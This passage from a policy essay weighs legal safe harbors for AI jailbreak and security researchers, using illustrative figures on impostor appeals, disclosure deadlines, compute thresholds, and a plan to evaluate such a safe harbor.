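Portugal adopted an exemption for good-faith security research in December 2025, too recently to usefully compare yearly totals. The same month, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act. If Parliament passes one, officials could avoid Belgium's problem by counting reports and surveying researchers before it takes effect.

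### Objections

Attackers could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reply that anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules loses protection. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block someone who may be an attacker.

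Suppose, with invented figures, that a company closes 10,000 accounts for jailbreaking and 100 of them belong to researchers. All 100 appeal, and so do 990 others who falsely claim to be researchers. A reviewer who judges 95% of each group correctly would restore the accounts of 95 researchers and about 50 impostors, so about a third of the restored accounts would belong to impostors. Requiring a university to approve researchers in advance should reduce the number of impostors, but it would exclude some independent researchers, who already find it harder to get companies' permission.

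Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". They argue that foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. A capable government might find them, but a published jailbreak can also help a fraudster who would not have found it alone. A 90-day delay before publication reduces this risk only if the company can fix the flaw in that time.

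Companies also object to promising a safe harbor because they cannot see what a researcher does with a jailbreak after she logs off. The model wording limits this risk by waiving the terms only for the research itself, so a company can still act against someone who sells the jailbreak to criminals. The company can no longer cite its terms to stop research it dislikes, but preventing that is one of the purposes of a safe harbor.

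A safe harbor's conditions can bring back legal uncertainty. Belgium's 24-hour limit for giving notice starts when the researcher should reasonably have known that she had found a potential flaw. Someone who notices something odd on Friday and confirms the flaw on Sunday may not know whether she has missed the deadline, and if she has, she loses the legal protection. The Centre checks whether researchers have met the conditions, but only the judicial authorities can decide. A better rule would start the 24 hours when the researcher first reproduces the flaw, and would let her correct a late notice if the delay harmed nobody.

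### Precise thresholds and broad standards

Rules on AI liability and releases can use precise thresholds or broad standards. With a precise threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ training operations, most developers know in advance whether a duty applies to them. With a broad standard such as "reasonable care", they have to guess what a court will decide. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules cost more to write than broad standards but less to follow and enforce. Precise rules are therefore most worthwhile for things that many people do often, such as routine tests before release.

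A precise threshold becomes outdated faster when technology changes quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in two years, so an equally dangerous model would fall below the EU threshold. Developers can also stop training just short of a threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models, which guards against both problems but makes the rule less predictable for developers near the threshold.

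Legislators can keep the broad duty and add an optional checklist. A developer that runs the listed tests would count as having taken reasonable care. The developer that gave up a $500,000 launch in the earlier table would then go ahead with it, as it would under a clear law.

However, this developer would have no legal reason to test for a new danger missing from the checklist. An agency would have to update the checklist often, and developers would then worry about the next version. Letting a model keep the protection it had at release would especially reassure open-weight developers, who cannot recall their models, but some models would stay protected after people had discovered new dangers in them.

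A safe harbor can also encourage companies to look for their own faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes schemes that reduce penalties for organisations that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and fix them. In the earlier example, where courts rarely punished ignorance, finding and removing a danger cost a company $3.4 million, while never looking cost $3 million. If disclosure halved what the company expected to pay in court, finding and removing the danger would cost $2.2 million, less than never looking. Halving those payments would require a law limiting what victims can claim, because a regulator can reduce only its own penalties.

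### A plan for checking a new safe harbor

The evaluator should start measuring at least a year before the safe harbor is announced. Researchers who know that protection is coming may postpone their projects, which would reduce activity just before the safe harbor begins and exaggerate its measured effect. The baseline should include valid reports, published tests, legal threats, account bans and the time companies take to fix flaws.

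The number of submissions is a poor measure of whether a safe harbor works. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the mythos era* reports that the security company paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions (19%). AI tools have made the problem worse. According to pwnkit's audit, the curl software project ended its bug bounty because of poor AI-generated reports.

Companies that adopt a safe harbor may already be growing friendlier to researchers faster than other companies, which would bias even a difference-in-differences comparison. Random assignment would avoid this problem. HackerOne already switches one safe harbor on by default, so it could switch its AI safe harbor on for a random half of new programmes and let the owners opt out. The evaluator would then compare the two halves, counting companies that opted out in the half they were assigned to.

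Researchers may also shift their work from non-adopters to adopters, which would exaggerate the measured gain. The evaluator should therefore report the change in the two groups' combined total, and count tests of open-weight models, which researchers might otherwise have run.

The comparison can detect only large effects. At HackerOne's rate of about 2.5 valid AI reports per programme, a group of 200 adopters and a group of 200 non-adopters would each receive about 500 reports a year. Even if chance were the only source of variation, difference-in-differences could reliably detect only effects of at least about 125 reports, or 25%. The middle estimate of the loss from the proposed US rule was only 0.9%, so the comparison would not detect the effect of a safe harbor that restored all of that work.

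A survey can find smaller groups of affected people. It could use the design described earlier for a survey of AI testers, but question the same people before and after the safe harbor starts. The evaluator needs to contact both people who stayed and people who quit, including authors who have stopped publishing on AI testing.

If 30% of researchers had dropped a project for legal reasons in the year before, a survey would need about 290 people in each round to detect a fall to 20%, assuming each round sampled different people. Surveying the same people twice would usually require fewer. If there are too few researchers for that, the evaluator should interview as many as possible and not report a percentage change.

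The evaluator should publish which results would count as failure before the safe harbor starts. Otherwise, supporters could pick out an encouraging number afterwards. These thresholds are suggestions.

| Measure after 18 months | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Share of exposed projects that researchers drop for legal reasons | It falls by less than a quarter, relative to non-adopters |
| Valid AI reports | The results rule out a rise of 25% or more |
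| Legal threats | An adopter threatens a researcher who, according to an independent reviewer, met the conditions |
| Account bans | More than one in ten researchers who win an appeal wait over 14 days to get their account back |
| Abuse | More than 5% of people who claim protection turn out to have used it as cover for crime |

The plan should also define an inconclusive result. If the data are consistent with both no change and a 25% rise in reports, the evaluator should extend the study or add more companies, and neither supporters nor critics should cite the result as proof.
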